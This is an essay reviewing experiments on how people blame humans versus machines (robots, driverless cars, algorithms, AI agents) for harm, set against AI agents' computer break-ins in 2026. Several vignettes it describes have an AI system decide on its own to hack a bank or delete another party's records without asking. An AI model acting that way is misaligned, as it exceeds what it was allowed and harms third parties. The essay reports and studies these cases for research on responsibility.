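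On Hampton's view of wrongdoing, the pharmacist may be better off in one respect if nobody is to blame, because she has suffered a loss but hasn't been insulted. A hacker's conduct would have implied that she didn't matter, but if everyone behind the agent took proper care, nobody has treated her that way. She may still find this frustrating, because she has nobody to direct her anger at.

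## Experiments that compare people with machines

Psychologists have studied how people judge harm done by people and by machines, which is a different question from whether a victim has reason to feel insulted as well as harmed. They have mostly used vignettes, short stories that differ in one controlled detail, such as whether a person or a robot did the damage. Most of the experiments with machines date from before 2025. Their participants judged imaginary robots and driverless cars at a time when few people had used an AI agent.

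### Same harm, different intention

When only people are involved, intention makes a large difference to blame. In *Moral contamination* (2023), participants read about somebody who knocked a child to the ground and broke the child's arm. Ratings of blame averaged 6.64 if he did it on purpose and 0.88 if he didn't, and ratings of the act's immorality averaged 6.14 and 0.56. His moral character made no detectable difference to either rating.

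Judgements of wrongness and blame depend on slightly different things, though. Fiery Cushman showed this in *Crime and Punishment* (2008) with stories that separately varied what a person wanted, what she believed would happen and what did happen. In one, a student is welding a sculpture with a partner, and the versions differ in whether she wants to burn the partner's hand, whether she believes the welding will burn it, and whether it does. Whether people thought she acted wrongly depended mainly on her beliefs and desires, but how much blame or punishment they thought she deserved also depended on whether she had caused an injury. This would help to explain why, if two laboratories are equally careless but only one causes harm, that one attracts more blame.

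Cushman's explanation is that we make moral judgements in two ways. We can start from an action and ask what was in the person's mind, or start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. He also found, oddly, that people were more lenient toward someone who tried and failed to do harm if the same harm then happened from another cause, which fits this account. Suppose a hacker fails to crash a hospital's server. Cushman's result suggests that people would want to punish him less if lightning crashed the server an hour later than if it had stayed up, presumably because they would attribute the crash to the lightning.

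People also want to punish bad intentions that hurt nobody. In *When empathy leads to aggression* (2025), support for punishment averaged 54.5 when somebody deliberately hurt another person and 21.4 when the harm was an accident. It averaged 37.1 for deliberate aggression against an object, so participants wanted harsher punishment for attacking a thing than for accidentally injuring a person.

Joshua Knobe's best-known experiment, from 2003, suggests that whether people call a harm intentional depends partly on how much they blame the person who caused it. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits. In one story the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. In both, the chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. Of the people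 who read the first story, 82 per cent said that he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read the second said that he helped it intentionally.

Nobody has settled why people judge the two effects differently. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (2015) uses behavioural and brain evidence to argue that emotion leads people to call the bad effect intentional, while a sense of what is statistically normal leads them to deny that the good effect was. *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios* suggests that the result depends heavily on Knobe's particular story, since most of what people do intentionally in ordinary life is meant to turn out well. Either way, we should be careful with surveys about the break-ins, because someone who says that a company "intentionally" let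 its agents loose may be using the word in what Scanlon called the wide sense, or may just be expressing disapproval.

Intention can change how much an injury seems to hurt. In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2008) gave people electric shocks that a partner appeared to control. The partner, who secretly worked for the researchers, chose between a task about the pitch of sounds and a "discomfort assessment", which meant a shock. In one version, the partner chose the shock. In the other, the partner chose the pitch task but the participant got a shock anyway, knowing that the experiment had swapped the two without the partner's knowledge. Forty-three people took part, according to Scientific American's *Pain on Purpose Hurts More*. Discover's *Why a Punch Hurts More If Your Attacker Really Meant It* gives average pain ratings of 3.62 for the intended shocks and 3.00 for the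 unintended ones, on a seven-point scale. Surprise doesn't explain the difference, because participants could see on a screen what was coming.

Gray and Wegner proposed that an intended harm communicates malice, which is close to Hampton's view of wrongdoing as an insult. But the partner in the unintended version had tried to spare the participant, and pain may be easier to bear when it comes from someone who meant well. An AI agent that breaks in shows its victim neither malice nor kindness, so it is hard to infer from this experiment how much its break-in would hurt.

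Intention also affects how large a harm looks to outsiders. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske described identical damage as either intended or unintended. People judged the intended damage to be worse and gave higher estimates of its financial cost, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. The effect seemed to come from a wish to blame somebody.

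Legal training doesn't remove the tendency to judge intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020) reports an experiment in which judges, attorneys and a comparison group rated the severity of harms from 1 to 9, using intentional and accidental cases that covered the same range of harm. All three groups rated the intentional harms as more severe. The judges and attorneys agreed with the comparison group about the intentional harms but gave the accidental ones lower ratings, so the gap was wider among them. Repair bills are therefore a better basis than impressions for comparing the damage from a hacker's break-in with the damage from an autonomous agent's.

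### Same act, different actor

In 2003, in an early comparison of people with computers, Alan Sanfey and his colleagues put 19 people in a brain scanner to play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The participants believed that some of the offers they received came from other people and others from a computer. They accepted every even split, but they refused offers of $1 or $2 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them.

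Refusing an offer costs the player money, so a refusal suggests resentment. But it takes money from the proposer only when the proposer is a person, so participants may have found the computer just as unfair and seen no point in punishing it.

Later researchers asked about blame directly. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues gave people a version of the trolley problem with either a human or a robot at the switch. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), which reviews such work, reports that participants thought it less wrong for the robot than for the human to divert the trolley and kill one person, but blamed the robot more if it did nothing and let several people die. They seemed to expect different things of the robot, as if it had less excuse for failing to choose the option with fewer deaths.

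Appearance also mattered in a 2016 follow-up, in which Malle's group added an AI system in a box and a robot that looked human. Participants blamed the human-looking robot about as much as the person, but blamed the more mechanical ones more for failing to save the larger number. In several of the group's experiments, 60 to 70 per cent of participants felt comfortable blaming an artificial agent at all, and an average blame rating may not show the large minority who didn't.

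*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and his co-authors, makes the boldest general claim. They gave Americans dozens of stories in which either a person or a machine did the same thing, and concluded that we judge people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, people would condemn the man with the grudge mainly for his grudge, and the research agent mainly for the files it opened. They might also judge an accident more harshly when a machine causes it, because a lack of bad intentions would excuse a machine less than a person. This would be a statistical interaction, since the effect of intention would depend on whether a person or a machine acted.

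*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies about employers who treated women unfairly in hiring. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, largely because they didn't think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. They were also less willing to hold the company legally liable. This is worrying because the company chose the algorithm and the rejected women lost the same jobs.

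But other experiments on unfair machines have had different results. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Joo-Wha Hong and Dmitri Williams in which either a person or an AI system relied on racist assumptions to decide whether a prisoner should get parole. Participants blamed the two equally and held them equally responsible. The results may differ because outrage is a reaction to someone's attitude, whereas a rating of responsibility may partly reflect who made the decision.

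More recent work hasn't resolved the disagreement. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) cites research in which people judged a human's harmful act to be more wrong, more blameworthy and more intentional than the same act by an AI system. It concludes from this that people see AI as a tool and shift the blame to its designers, but it also reports that people use words such as "intend" to describe what AI systems do.

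*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025) found that people saw a human driver as more of a moral agent than an AI driver, with average ratings of 3.52 and 3.06. The difference came entirely from cases in which the driver chose to save the greater number, where the human scored 4.34 and the AI 3.30. When the driver followed a moral rule against such trade-offs, the scores were 2.68 and 2.80, too close to tell apart. Perhaps people give a human credit for making a painful choice and assume a machine was only calculating.

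### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer ran an experiment of their own that comes closer than most to separating the actor from the actor's state of mind. In their story, a farming company called Shill & Co. grows potatoes, and Jarvis manages the fields. Jarvis uses a new fertilizer to increase the yield, and the fertilizer pollutes the local groundwater. The researchers varied three things:

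- Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions.
- Jarvis knows about the pollution, or doesn't.
- A dry season makes the pollution severe and many people fall seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes it and nobody does.

Each of 513 Americans read one of the resulting twelve versions. On seven-point scales, they rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that Jarvis "knew" he would pollute the groundwater and "wanted" to.

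The table gives partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor explains after allowing for the other factors.

| What the story varied | Effect on wrongness | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, company or robot | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Whether people fell ill | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Jarvis's knowledge affected participants' judgments far more than whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Participants thought that the robot acted just as wrongly as the employee. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less. In an earlier draft, Stuart and Kneer had predicted that people would blame the employee most, the company less and the robot least, because people would doubt that companies and robots really know things. But participants rated knowledge and desire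 much the same for all three.

This result fits poorly with Hidalgo's claim that people judge machines mainly by outcomes. If they did, knowledge should have affected judgments of the robot less than judgments of the employee, and the illness should have affected them more. Knowledge had about the same effect on the perceived wrongness of all three agents' actions. There was a hint that its effect on blame varied with the agent, but this fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. However, the experiment varied knowledge, not intention. Jarvis's goal is potatoes in every version, and participants mostly disagreed that Jarvis wanted to pollute anything. Jarvis is reckless when it has the knowledge, but no version has a robot that aims at harm, so the experiment doesn't provide the full comparison between a hacker and an AI agent.

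Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people meant it literally when they said that the robot knew, or were speaking loosely, as we do when we say that a car with a flashing indicator "wants" to change lanes. On a second screen, participants rated four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in scare quotes), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If people had been speaking loosely, they should have preferred the more cautious statements for the robot. They showed no such preference, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people really attribute knowledge to robots.

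The check is weaker than it looks. Half of the stories stated that "Jarvis knows this", so people who agreed may only have been repeating what they had read. The four statements could also all be true together, so someone who thought "had information" described the robot best had no reason to rate "knew" low. People may also answer differently when the question is blunter. Stuart and Kneer cite a study by Banks in which about 60 per cent of participants said no when asked directly whether a robot had a mind.

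Their strangest finding is that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. People usually blame someone more when things turn out badly, and participants did this to the employee and the company when these hadn't known about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer call the robot result the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when real harm has occurred, people want a human being to answer for it, and play down the robot's guilt so they can keep looking for one. When nobody is harmed, there is nothing to answer for, and people can blame the robot freely. If that is right, people may be trying to close the responsibility gap even if they don't know the concept.

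The effect may not be real, though the explanation for it is attractive. Only about 40 people read each version. When the robot knew about the pollution, the difference in blame had a p-value of 0.047, which means that a difference at least that large would turn up by chance nearly one time in twenty if outcomes had no effect on blame. When the robot didn't know, the p-value was 0.078, which researchers don't normally count as a finding.

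Kneer and Stuart used the potato farm again in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, with 347 participants, and the effect didn't reappear. In this experiment, Jarvis is always a robot and always uses the fertilizer despite a 20 per cent risk of pollution. Whether anybody fell ill made no significant difference to how much people blamed it, but how sophisticated the robot was did. The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced one had those concepts too, could hold a conversation, and formed theories about what people were thinking. The most advanced also had something like emotions and had learned "distress" from a low battery or an overheating motor.

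Participants thought the simplest robot less reckless than the other two, and blamed it less. The emotions made no difference, though they were rather thin, such as a reaction to a low battery. Unlike Véliz, participants seem to have thought that understanding people was enough for a machine to be blamed. They judged all three robots' actions about equally wrong, so they apparently accepted that a robot could act wrongly yet deserve little blame. The simplest robot is hard to judge because of a flaw in the story, in which it is supposed to be aware of a risk of pollution without having the concept of pollution.

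### Blaming the makers as well

Kneer and Stuart also asked participants to judge Shill & Co., the company that used the robot. Participants thought the company more reckless, and its decision more wrong, when the robot was the simplest kind. The difference in blame was in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance. Kneer and Stuart take this as a sign that a company could escape some blame by using more sophisticated machines. Another possible explanation is that leaving a farm to a robot with no concept of human health really is more careless.

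The best evidence on whether blaming the machine excuses its makers comes from *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023). Its three studies, with 1,153 participants in all, let people blame an AI system, its developer and its user separately. In the first study, an AI system rejects a woman's job application. In the other two, a hospital's AI system classes a patient as non-critical, and she waits eight hours before she either gets some medicine or dies. Depending on the version, the system gave no explanation, gave a respectable reason, or said that the decision was due to the applicant's or patient's sex or, in the last study, race.

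A discriminatory reason increased blame for the developer and, to a smaller extent, for the user. Across the three studies, it made almost no difference to blame for the AI system. This helps reconcile the findings on discrimination. People may feel less outrage at a prejudiced algorithm than at a prejudiced manager, as Bigman found, and still blame the algorithm's developer for the prejudice.

The patient's death increased blame for everyone, most of all for the hospital. Blame for the AI system rose in both studies that varied the outcome. The increase for the AI system was small, but it is the opposite of Stuart and Kneer's inverse outcome effect, and these studies were larger. Participants could also blame two human targets, which should have made it easy to excuse the machine.

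Participants' explanations of their own answers best predicted how much they blamed the AI system. In 417 of the 993 usable explanations, participants treated the machine as a real contributor ("the AI made the judgment"), and in 174 they rejected the idea of blaming software. The first group blamed the AI system about as much as its developer and user, whereas the second hardly blamed it. A statistical model that included these explanations accounted for about 44 per cent of the variation in blame for the machine, compared with about 3 per cent without them. Part of this result is unsurprising, since people who say nobody can blame software are unlikely to blame it, but it does show that the average rating describes few of the participants.

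Participants who blamed the machine didn't blame the developer less. If anything, those who stressed the machine's part in the decision blamed the developer slightly more. This is some evidence against Véliz's worry that treating machines as wrongdoers would let their builders escape blame. But the questionnaire about the stories named the developer and asked about him, whereas a newspaper headline about a "rogue" agent may not mention him at all.

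Lima and colleagues also told some participants that the hospital's system had learned which patients to put first without explicit rules from its developer. They expected this to make the system seem more independent, but it barely did. Many of these participants still thought of the machine as something that somebody had programmed, whereas Matthias thought that makers would lose control of machines that learn.

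People judge differently when everyone in the story is human. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (2026) describes harms caused by two people acting in sequence. Participants blamed the second person more than the first and thought he deserved more punishment. They explained their judgements of the first person more by his intent, and of the second mostly by what he physically did. If the last agent in the chain is an AI, people seem readier to hold someone earlier in the chain responsible.

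### Two answers about driverless cars

The most direct contradiction in this research is between two papers on driverless cars, both co-written by Edmond Awad. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) found that people blame the machine less than the human, while *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that they blame it more.

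Awad and colleagues described cars with two drivers, one to drive and one to monitor and step in if necessary. Either could be a person or a machine. In some stories the main driver does everything right, and the monitor wrongly takes over and kills a pedestrian. Participants then blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, and blamed it about equally whether it was human or a machine. In other stories the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the monitor fails to step in, so both are at fault. These are the average ratings from the 786 people in one study, on a 100-point scale that combines blame with having caused the death:

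| Main driver | Monitor | Rating of main driver | Rating of monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

The machine gets less blame when it and a human both make a mistake, whichever of them is driving. Awad and colleagues saw the same pattern in the reaction to a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Neither the driver nor the car's Autopilot had braked for a lorry. The press spread a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it.

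Franklin and colleagues studied blame for crashes in cars with only one driver. In one study of 198 people and another of 317, each participant read several stories with either a human or a machine at the wheel throughout. The situations were simple, complex or unusual, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. People blamed both kinds of driver less as the situations got harder. In the second study, the average blame per story was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unusual ones and 47 in complex ones. Overall, people blamed the machine more, although the researchers acknowledge that the difference was small.

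People may shift blame from a machine to a human when the story includes both, but that can't be the whole reason the two papers differ. Awad and colleagues also tested cars with a single driver, and when that driver failed to swerve, the human scored 75.7 and the machine 75.6. On those figures, Franklin and colleagues should have found no difference between human and machine.

The remaining disagreement may come from whom participants could rate. Awad's participants always rated a second party, so someone who thought that the passenger of a fully automated car shared the blame could say so in a separate rating. The passenger scored about 33 despite having nothing to do with the driving. Franklin's participants could rate only the driver, so anyone who wanted to blame the manufacturer of an automated car had to do it by blaming the car. The situations also differed in difficulty. Awad's were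 all simple, while in Franklin's second study the difference between human and machine appeared mainly in the harder situations and was unclear in the simple ones. Attitudes may also have changed, since Awad's team collected the data for its single-driver comparison in 2017 and Franklin's paper came out after a self-driving car had killed Elaine Herzberg.

Franklin and colleagues found that participants thought a mistake slightly more likely from the machine than from a person, so disappointment that the machine didn't drive better does not seem to explain why people might judge machines harshly. The researchers thought people might instead hold machines to a higher standard, however well they expect them to drive. Participants who trusted automated cars more did blame them more, which fits this idea, but trust explained less than 3 per cent of the variation.

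For AI agents, Awad's cases in which the driver and the car both make mistakes are probably the closer comparison, since a company normally gives somebody the job of watching what its agents do. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) found that people blame these drivers, even though humans are bad at staying alert while a machine does the work and need time to understand what is happening when it suddenly fails. An employee who has to watch thousands of an agent's actions would have the same difficulty, and if she and the agent both failed, people would probably blame her more than the agent.

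## Experiments on AI hacking and on jurors' blame

Unlike a driverless car that hits a pedestrian by mistake, the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were using a method that worked. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people judge cases like the agents' hacking. In their basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides on its own that hacking is the most efficient way and breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars.

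Carro and Lagnado varied this story across five studies, with participants from Britain and the United States. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how far each party had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party. Each party had its own scale, so participants could blame the AI system more without blaming Brown less.

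### Who chose to hack

In the first study, 50 people read the basic story. On average, they rated the AI system 78 for blame and Brown 45. They also rated the system higher for causing the losses (80 against 42) and for being able to foresee them (68 against 38). Participants mentioned intentions or foresight in 26 per cent of their explanations, autonomy in 20 per cent and a broken rule in 18 per cent. Brown's blame rating is quite high given that he only asked for money, perhaps because some participants thought it careless to give a powerful system such a vague order.

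The second study varied how much the system decided for itself, with a little over 50 people reading each version.

| The AI system's autonomy | Who chooses the goal | Who chooses to hack | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Brown | Brown | 87 | 47 |
| Medium | Brown | The AI system | 50 | 74 |
| High | The AI system | The AI system | 49 | 73 |

In the low version, Brown tells the system to infiltrate accounts at the bank. In the high version, he only mentions that he hopes to raise money for a political campaign, and the system concludes that money would increase its own influence.

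The choice to hack shifts from Brown to the system between the low and medium versions, and so does much of the blame. Some of the shift in blame may be due to the wording, since only the low version calls Brown "a malicious user". Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference between the medium and high versions on any of the four scales. With groups of this size, a difference of several points could easily go undetected, but there is no sign of one in the average blame ratings.

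People seem to care much more about who chose the harmful means than about who chose the goal. The article in Social Europe argued that a real agent must originate its own goals, but participants don't seem to have applied that test. Oddly, they blamed Brown no less when he asked for nothing. This may be because the story presents his remarks as the trigger for the system's behaviour.

### The same hack by a person

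The third study provides the closest available comparison between a human hacker and an AI one. Carro and Lagnado kept most of the wording but swapped the roles, so that the AI system tells Brown to "generate money quickly" and Brown decides by himself to hack the bank. In a second version, the system tells Brown to hack the bank and he does. The table compares these results with the matching ones from the second study.

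| Instruction | Who gives it | Who hacks | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money | Brown | The AI system | 50 | 74 |
| Make money | The AI system | Brown | 26 | 94 |
| Hack the bank | Brown | The AI system | 87 | 47 |
| Hack the bank | The AI system | Brown | 57 | 87 |

Participants gave a person who independently decided to hack a bank a blame rating of about 94. They gave an AI system that made the same decision about 74, which is lower but still substantial. Stuart and Kneer's participants had likewise blamed a robot somewhat less than an employee for polluting the groundwater.

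The 94 and the 74 come from separate studies, so Carro and Lagnado did not randomly assign people to the two stories. The people who judged the human hacker were also older, with an average age of 45 against 38. But the 20-point gap is large compared with how much individual answers varied, so the difference between the groups seems unlikely to explain all of it.

Participants may have made different assumptions about what the two hackers knew. They rated Brown's ability to foresee the losses at 81 and the AI system's at 69, so some of the 20-point gap may reflect doubts about the system's knowledge. The gap might narrow if the story said the system knew that the money belonged to other people and that taking it was a crime.

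Being under orders also reduced blame for the machine much more than for the man. The system's blame was 74 when it chose to hack and 47 when Brown had told it to, a difference of 27 points, compared with only 7 for Brown. The gap between person and machine was therefore about 20 points when the hacker made the choice and about 40 when somebody else did, and a full comparison needs to look for interactions of this kind. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a man as free to refuse an instruction and an AI system as much less free.

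The study still leaves out one of the four cases, where Brown breaks into the bank's systems by accident. So we can't tell from these results how much less people would blame a human hacker who meant no harm.

### A careless developer

In the 2026 break-ins, the company that built the models was often also using them. Brown is only a customer. The first three studies don't mention who made the system, but the fourth adds the system's developer.

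In the low-autonomy version, the developer had discovered during testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the medium version, the developer hadn't done enough safety testing to meet current technical standards, and experts thought proper tests could have revealed the problem. Brown also behaves differently in this version, going grocery shopping after he asks for money, although the developer expects users to watch the system continuously.

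| Version | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack; the developer ignored a known danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money; the developer didn't test enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix because its main results paragraph for this study mistakenly repeats text about the next study. When nobody had ordered the hack, participants blamed the developer most, significantly more than they blamed the system that carried it out.

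Participants also blamed the developer about equally for ignoring a known danger and for failing to look for one. The law usually treats the first as worse. But only the story about the developer who ignored a danger also includes a man who ordered the crime, so this isn't a clean test of the distinction. Participants did rate the two developers differently on what they could foresee, giving 81 to the one who had seen the test results and 62 to the other.

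When the story included a developer, Brown's blame for asking for money was 36, compared with 50 in the second study. This is more surprising because he had left the system unattended to go shopping, which ought to have made him look worse. The AI system's blame did not change significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party affects only how people judge the other humans.

Their fifth study makes that conclusion doubtful. Its story has no developer but divides the AI system into a language model, which interprets Brown's request and plans the steps, and a tool that carries them out. When Brown asked only for money, his blame was just 28, even though the story contained no other human. Participants may blame Brown less whenever they have more parties to think about, human or not. The participants in the fourth and fifth studies were also about eight years older on average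 than those in the second.

In the same version of the fifth study, participants gave the tool 79 for blame and the language model 70, although the model had planned the hack and directed the tool. They may have focused on whatever was closest to the stolen money. The story also describes the tool as acting "autonomously", which could have made it sound less like an instrument. When Brown ordered the hack, participants blamed the two parts almost equally, at 50 and 48, and gave Brown 93.

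Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible for what an autonomous system does. This seems right as a description of how people react. But both developers in their stories were careless, and the philosophers who believe in the gap worry mainly about careful ones. To learn whether people see a gap in those cases, we would need a story in which the developer had done everything it should.

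### Jurors who blame the software

Participants in these studies could blame the AI system as much as they liked, but an American jury can't hold an AI system liable, because it is not a legal person and can't compensate anyone. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the blame that jurors would otherwise give it. They registered their plan before collecting data and asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm. They first taught the jurors that conduct counts as legal fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

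Each juror judged two of four cases. In the case most like a break-in by an AI agent, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, without mentioning that a neighbour's online shop uses the same server. The system finds the server full and deletes old order records without asking, most of which turn out to be the neighbour's. The neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending free backups, loses $100,000. The other three cases were about a scam that used a cloned voice, a man who damaged his kidneys trying to lose weight, and an AI system that leaked an unpublished novel.

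The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI system, and the system itself. Of the 190 jurors whose answers to both cases passed a comprehension check, 69 (36 per cent) gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. One assigned it 65 per cent for deleting the records "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35 per cent, but said that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

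The amount of blame jurors placed on the software was at most weakly related to whether they thought of AI systems as having minds. It had correlations of only about 0.1 with how far they thought the AI systems they used could plan or control themselves, or feel pain or pleasure.

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. Three jurors had given identical answers about the leaked novel and now went different ways:

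| | Victim | User | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 35 | 40 | 15 |
| First juror's new answer | 10 | 35 | 55 | – |
| Second juror's new answer | 12 | 41 | 47 | – |
| Third juror's new answer | 25 | 45 | 30 | – |

The first juror moved the system's whole share to the company. The second divided each of the other three parties' shares by 0.85, which kept their proportions and made them add up to 100 again. The third assigned much more fault to the victim and the user than before, and less to the company.

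Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the system's share goes to the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. Under the absolute measure, the company should take the whole share, so both the second and third jurors' answers count as leakage. Under the proportional measure, the other shares should all grow at the same rate, so only the third juror's answer counts. Among the answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 of 97 (73 per cent) showed leakage by the absolute measure and 26 of 95 (27 per cent) by the proportional measure. The second total omits two answers that had blamed the AI system for everything, because they left no other shares to enlarge.

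Both percentages count the answers in which some blame moved, but they don't measure how much. The right measure depends on what we want to know. If the company ought to answer for its software as an employer answers for its staff, the absolute measure shows how often jurors fell short of that. But the second juror still blamed the three parties in the same proportions, so the proportional measure is better evidence that jurors turned against the victim or user. Some of that movement could still be ordinary second thoughts, because no comparison group divided the fault again with the AI system still on the list.

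The company also shouldn't be assumed to deserve the whole share. In two of the cases, the voice scam and the kidney damage, the researchers wrote the story so that the company contributed nothing to the harm. About a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI system were about these two cases, and jurors who blamed the user or the victim in them may have been right.

These shifts could cost a victim a lot of money. Under the most common kind of rule, a victim loses compensation in proportion to his own fault, so the third juror's change of mind would reduce the novelist's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000. Under a stricter rule, a victim with any fault gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues propose making a careless company and a careless user each liable for everything the victim can recover. This would help the victim if the user couldn't pay, but he would still lose compensation for any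 fault jurors had shifted onto him.

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers explained how fault determines compensation. Some jurors learned of rules under which compensation changes abruptly at a threshold, such as when a company's fault reaches 51 per cent. Few of them moved their answers across the threshold in response. Of the 258 answers from jurors who knew of such a rule, 10 crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who didn't.

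The explanations from jurors who crossed the threshold are more informative than the numbers. One juror raised the company's fault for the leaked novel from 10 per cent to exactly 51, which made it liable for all the compensation the novelist could recover. The juror justified this by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, though nothing in the story supported this. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50 per cent to 49, just enough for him to be paid, and gave the same reasons as before.

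### Two theories of blame

That juror may have reconsidered the facts and then changed the verdict, or may have wanted a different verdict and found facts to support it. Psychologists disagree in a similar way about blame in general. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, contrast "blame-late" models, in which people infer what was in someone's mind before blaming that person, with "blame-early" models, in which blame comes first.

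In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) gives early reactions a central role. In his culpable control model, people blame someone according to how much control they think he had over a harm. Alicke distinguishes three kinds of control, each a matter of degree. A hacker controls his behaviour if he breaks in freely and on purpose. He has causal control if his break-in did much to produce the damage. He controls the outcome if he wanted the damage and it came about as he expected.

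So far this is fairly close to how a philosopher or judge might reason. But people also have immediate feelings about the harm and everyone involved, and Alicke thinks these feelings affect their judgements of control. Someone who dislikes the hacker may exaggerate his control, accept weaker evidence against him or look for facts that support blaming him. Alicke calls this "blame validation". He also thinks people tend to overestimate how much control human beings have.

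In an earlier experiment, *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) described a driver who has an accident while speeding. Participants named the driver as the main cause more often when he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine than to hide an anniversary present for his parents. His reason for speeding could not have changed how his speed contributed to the crash. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) goes further and describes blame as an automatic judgement that can overwhelm people's inclination to forgive.

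Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe a more orderly process, which they call the path model. It has people ask a series of questions:

1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it?
3. Did the agent do so intentionally?
4. If so, did the agent have reasons that justified it?
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and was the agent able to?

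The answer to the third question determines whether people go on to the fourth or the fifth. In the basic hacking story, for example, the AI system chose to hack, so people would consider whether it had a good reason. Brown didn't choose to hack, so they would consider whether he should and could have prevented it.

Malle and colleagues allow that emotion can influence the answers. They think people keep to this structure because blame can do serious damage, so others expect anyone who blames a person to give grounds. A person can call an act wrong without explaining why, but saying that a man deserves blame and refusing to give a reason would sound unacceptable. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the model, adds that communities set standards for how much evidence blame requires.

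### How well the theories fit

The path model explains most of the results of the first two hacking studies. Whoever chooses the hack does so intentionally and without a good reason, and so gets more blame than a party who at worst failed to prevent it. It also explains why it made no difference whether the AI system had chosen its own goal, since the hack was intentional and unjustified either way.

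The role swap is harder for Malle and colleagues' theory to explain. Brown and the AI system each cause the losses and choose to hack without a good reason, so by that theory they should deserve about the same blame. Malle and colleagues could reply that people doubt whether a machine fully intends anything, or that carrying out a request is a better reason for software than for a man. Either might be true, but Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants about them.

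Carro and Lagnado prefer Alicke's model, which works well when one party orders another to hack. An AI system that hacks on instructions seems to have little control over its behaviour, whereas a man could have refused, which would explain why the order excused the system but hardly excused Brown. But when the hacker chose the hack, Carro and Lagnado credit Brown and the AI system with the same kinds of control, which leaves the difference between 94 and 74 unexplained. Alicke's model could explain it if people overestimate human control or dislike a greedy man more than a greedy machine. The studies measured neither perceived control nor dislike, so nobody has checked.

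Participants' ratings of causes offer some indirect support for Alicke. When the hacker chose the hack, participants rated Brown at 93 as a cause of the losses and the AI system at 80. Yet they thought the losses about as unlikely without Brown as without the AI system, with ratings of 23 and 19 that did not differ significantly. If each hacker made the same difference to what happened, something else must have raised Brown's rating as a cause, and blame is an obvious candidate. Participants may also have taken "cause" to mean something like "is responsible for". In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the path model, Spellman suggested that influence runs in both directions, with people going back and forth between blame, causes and what would otherwise have happened.

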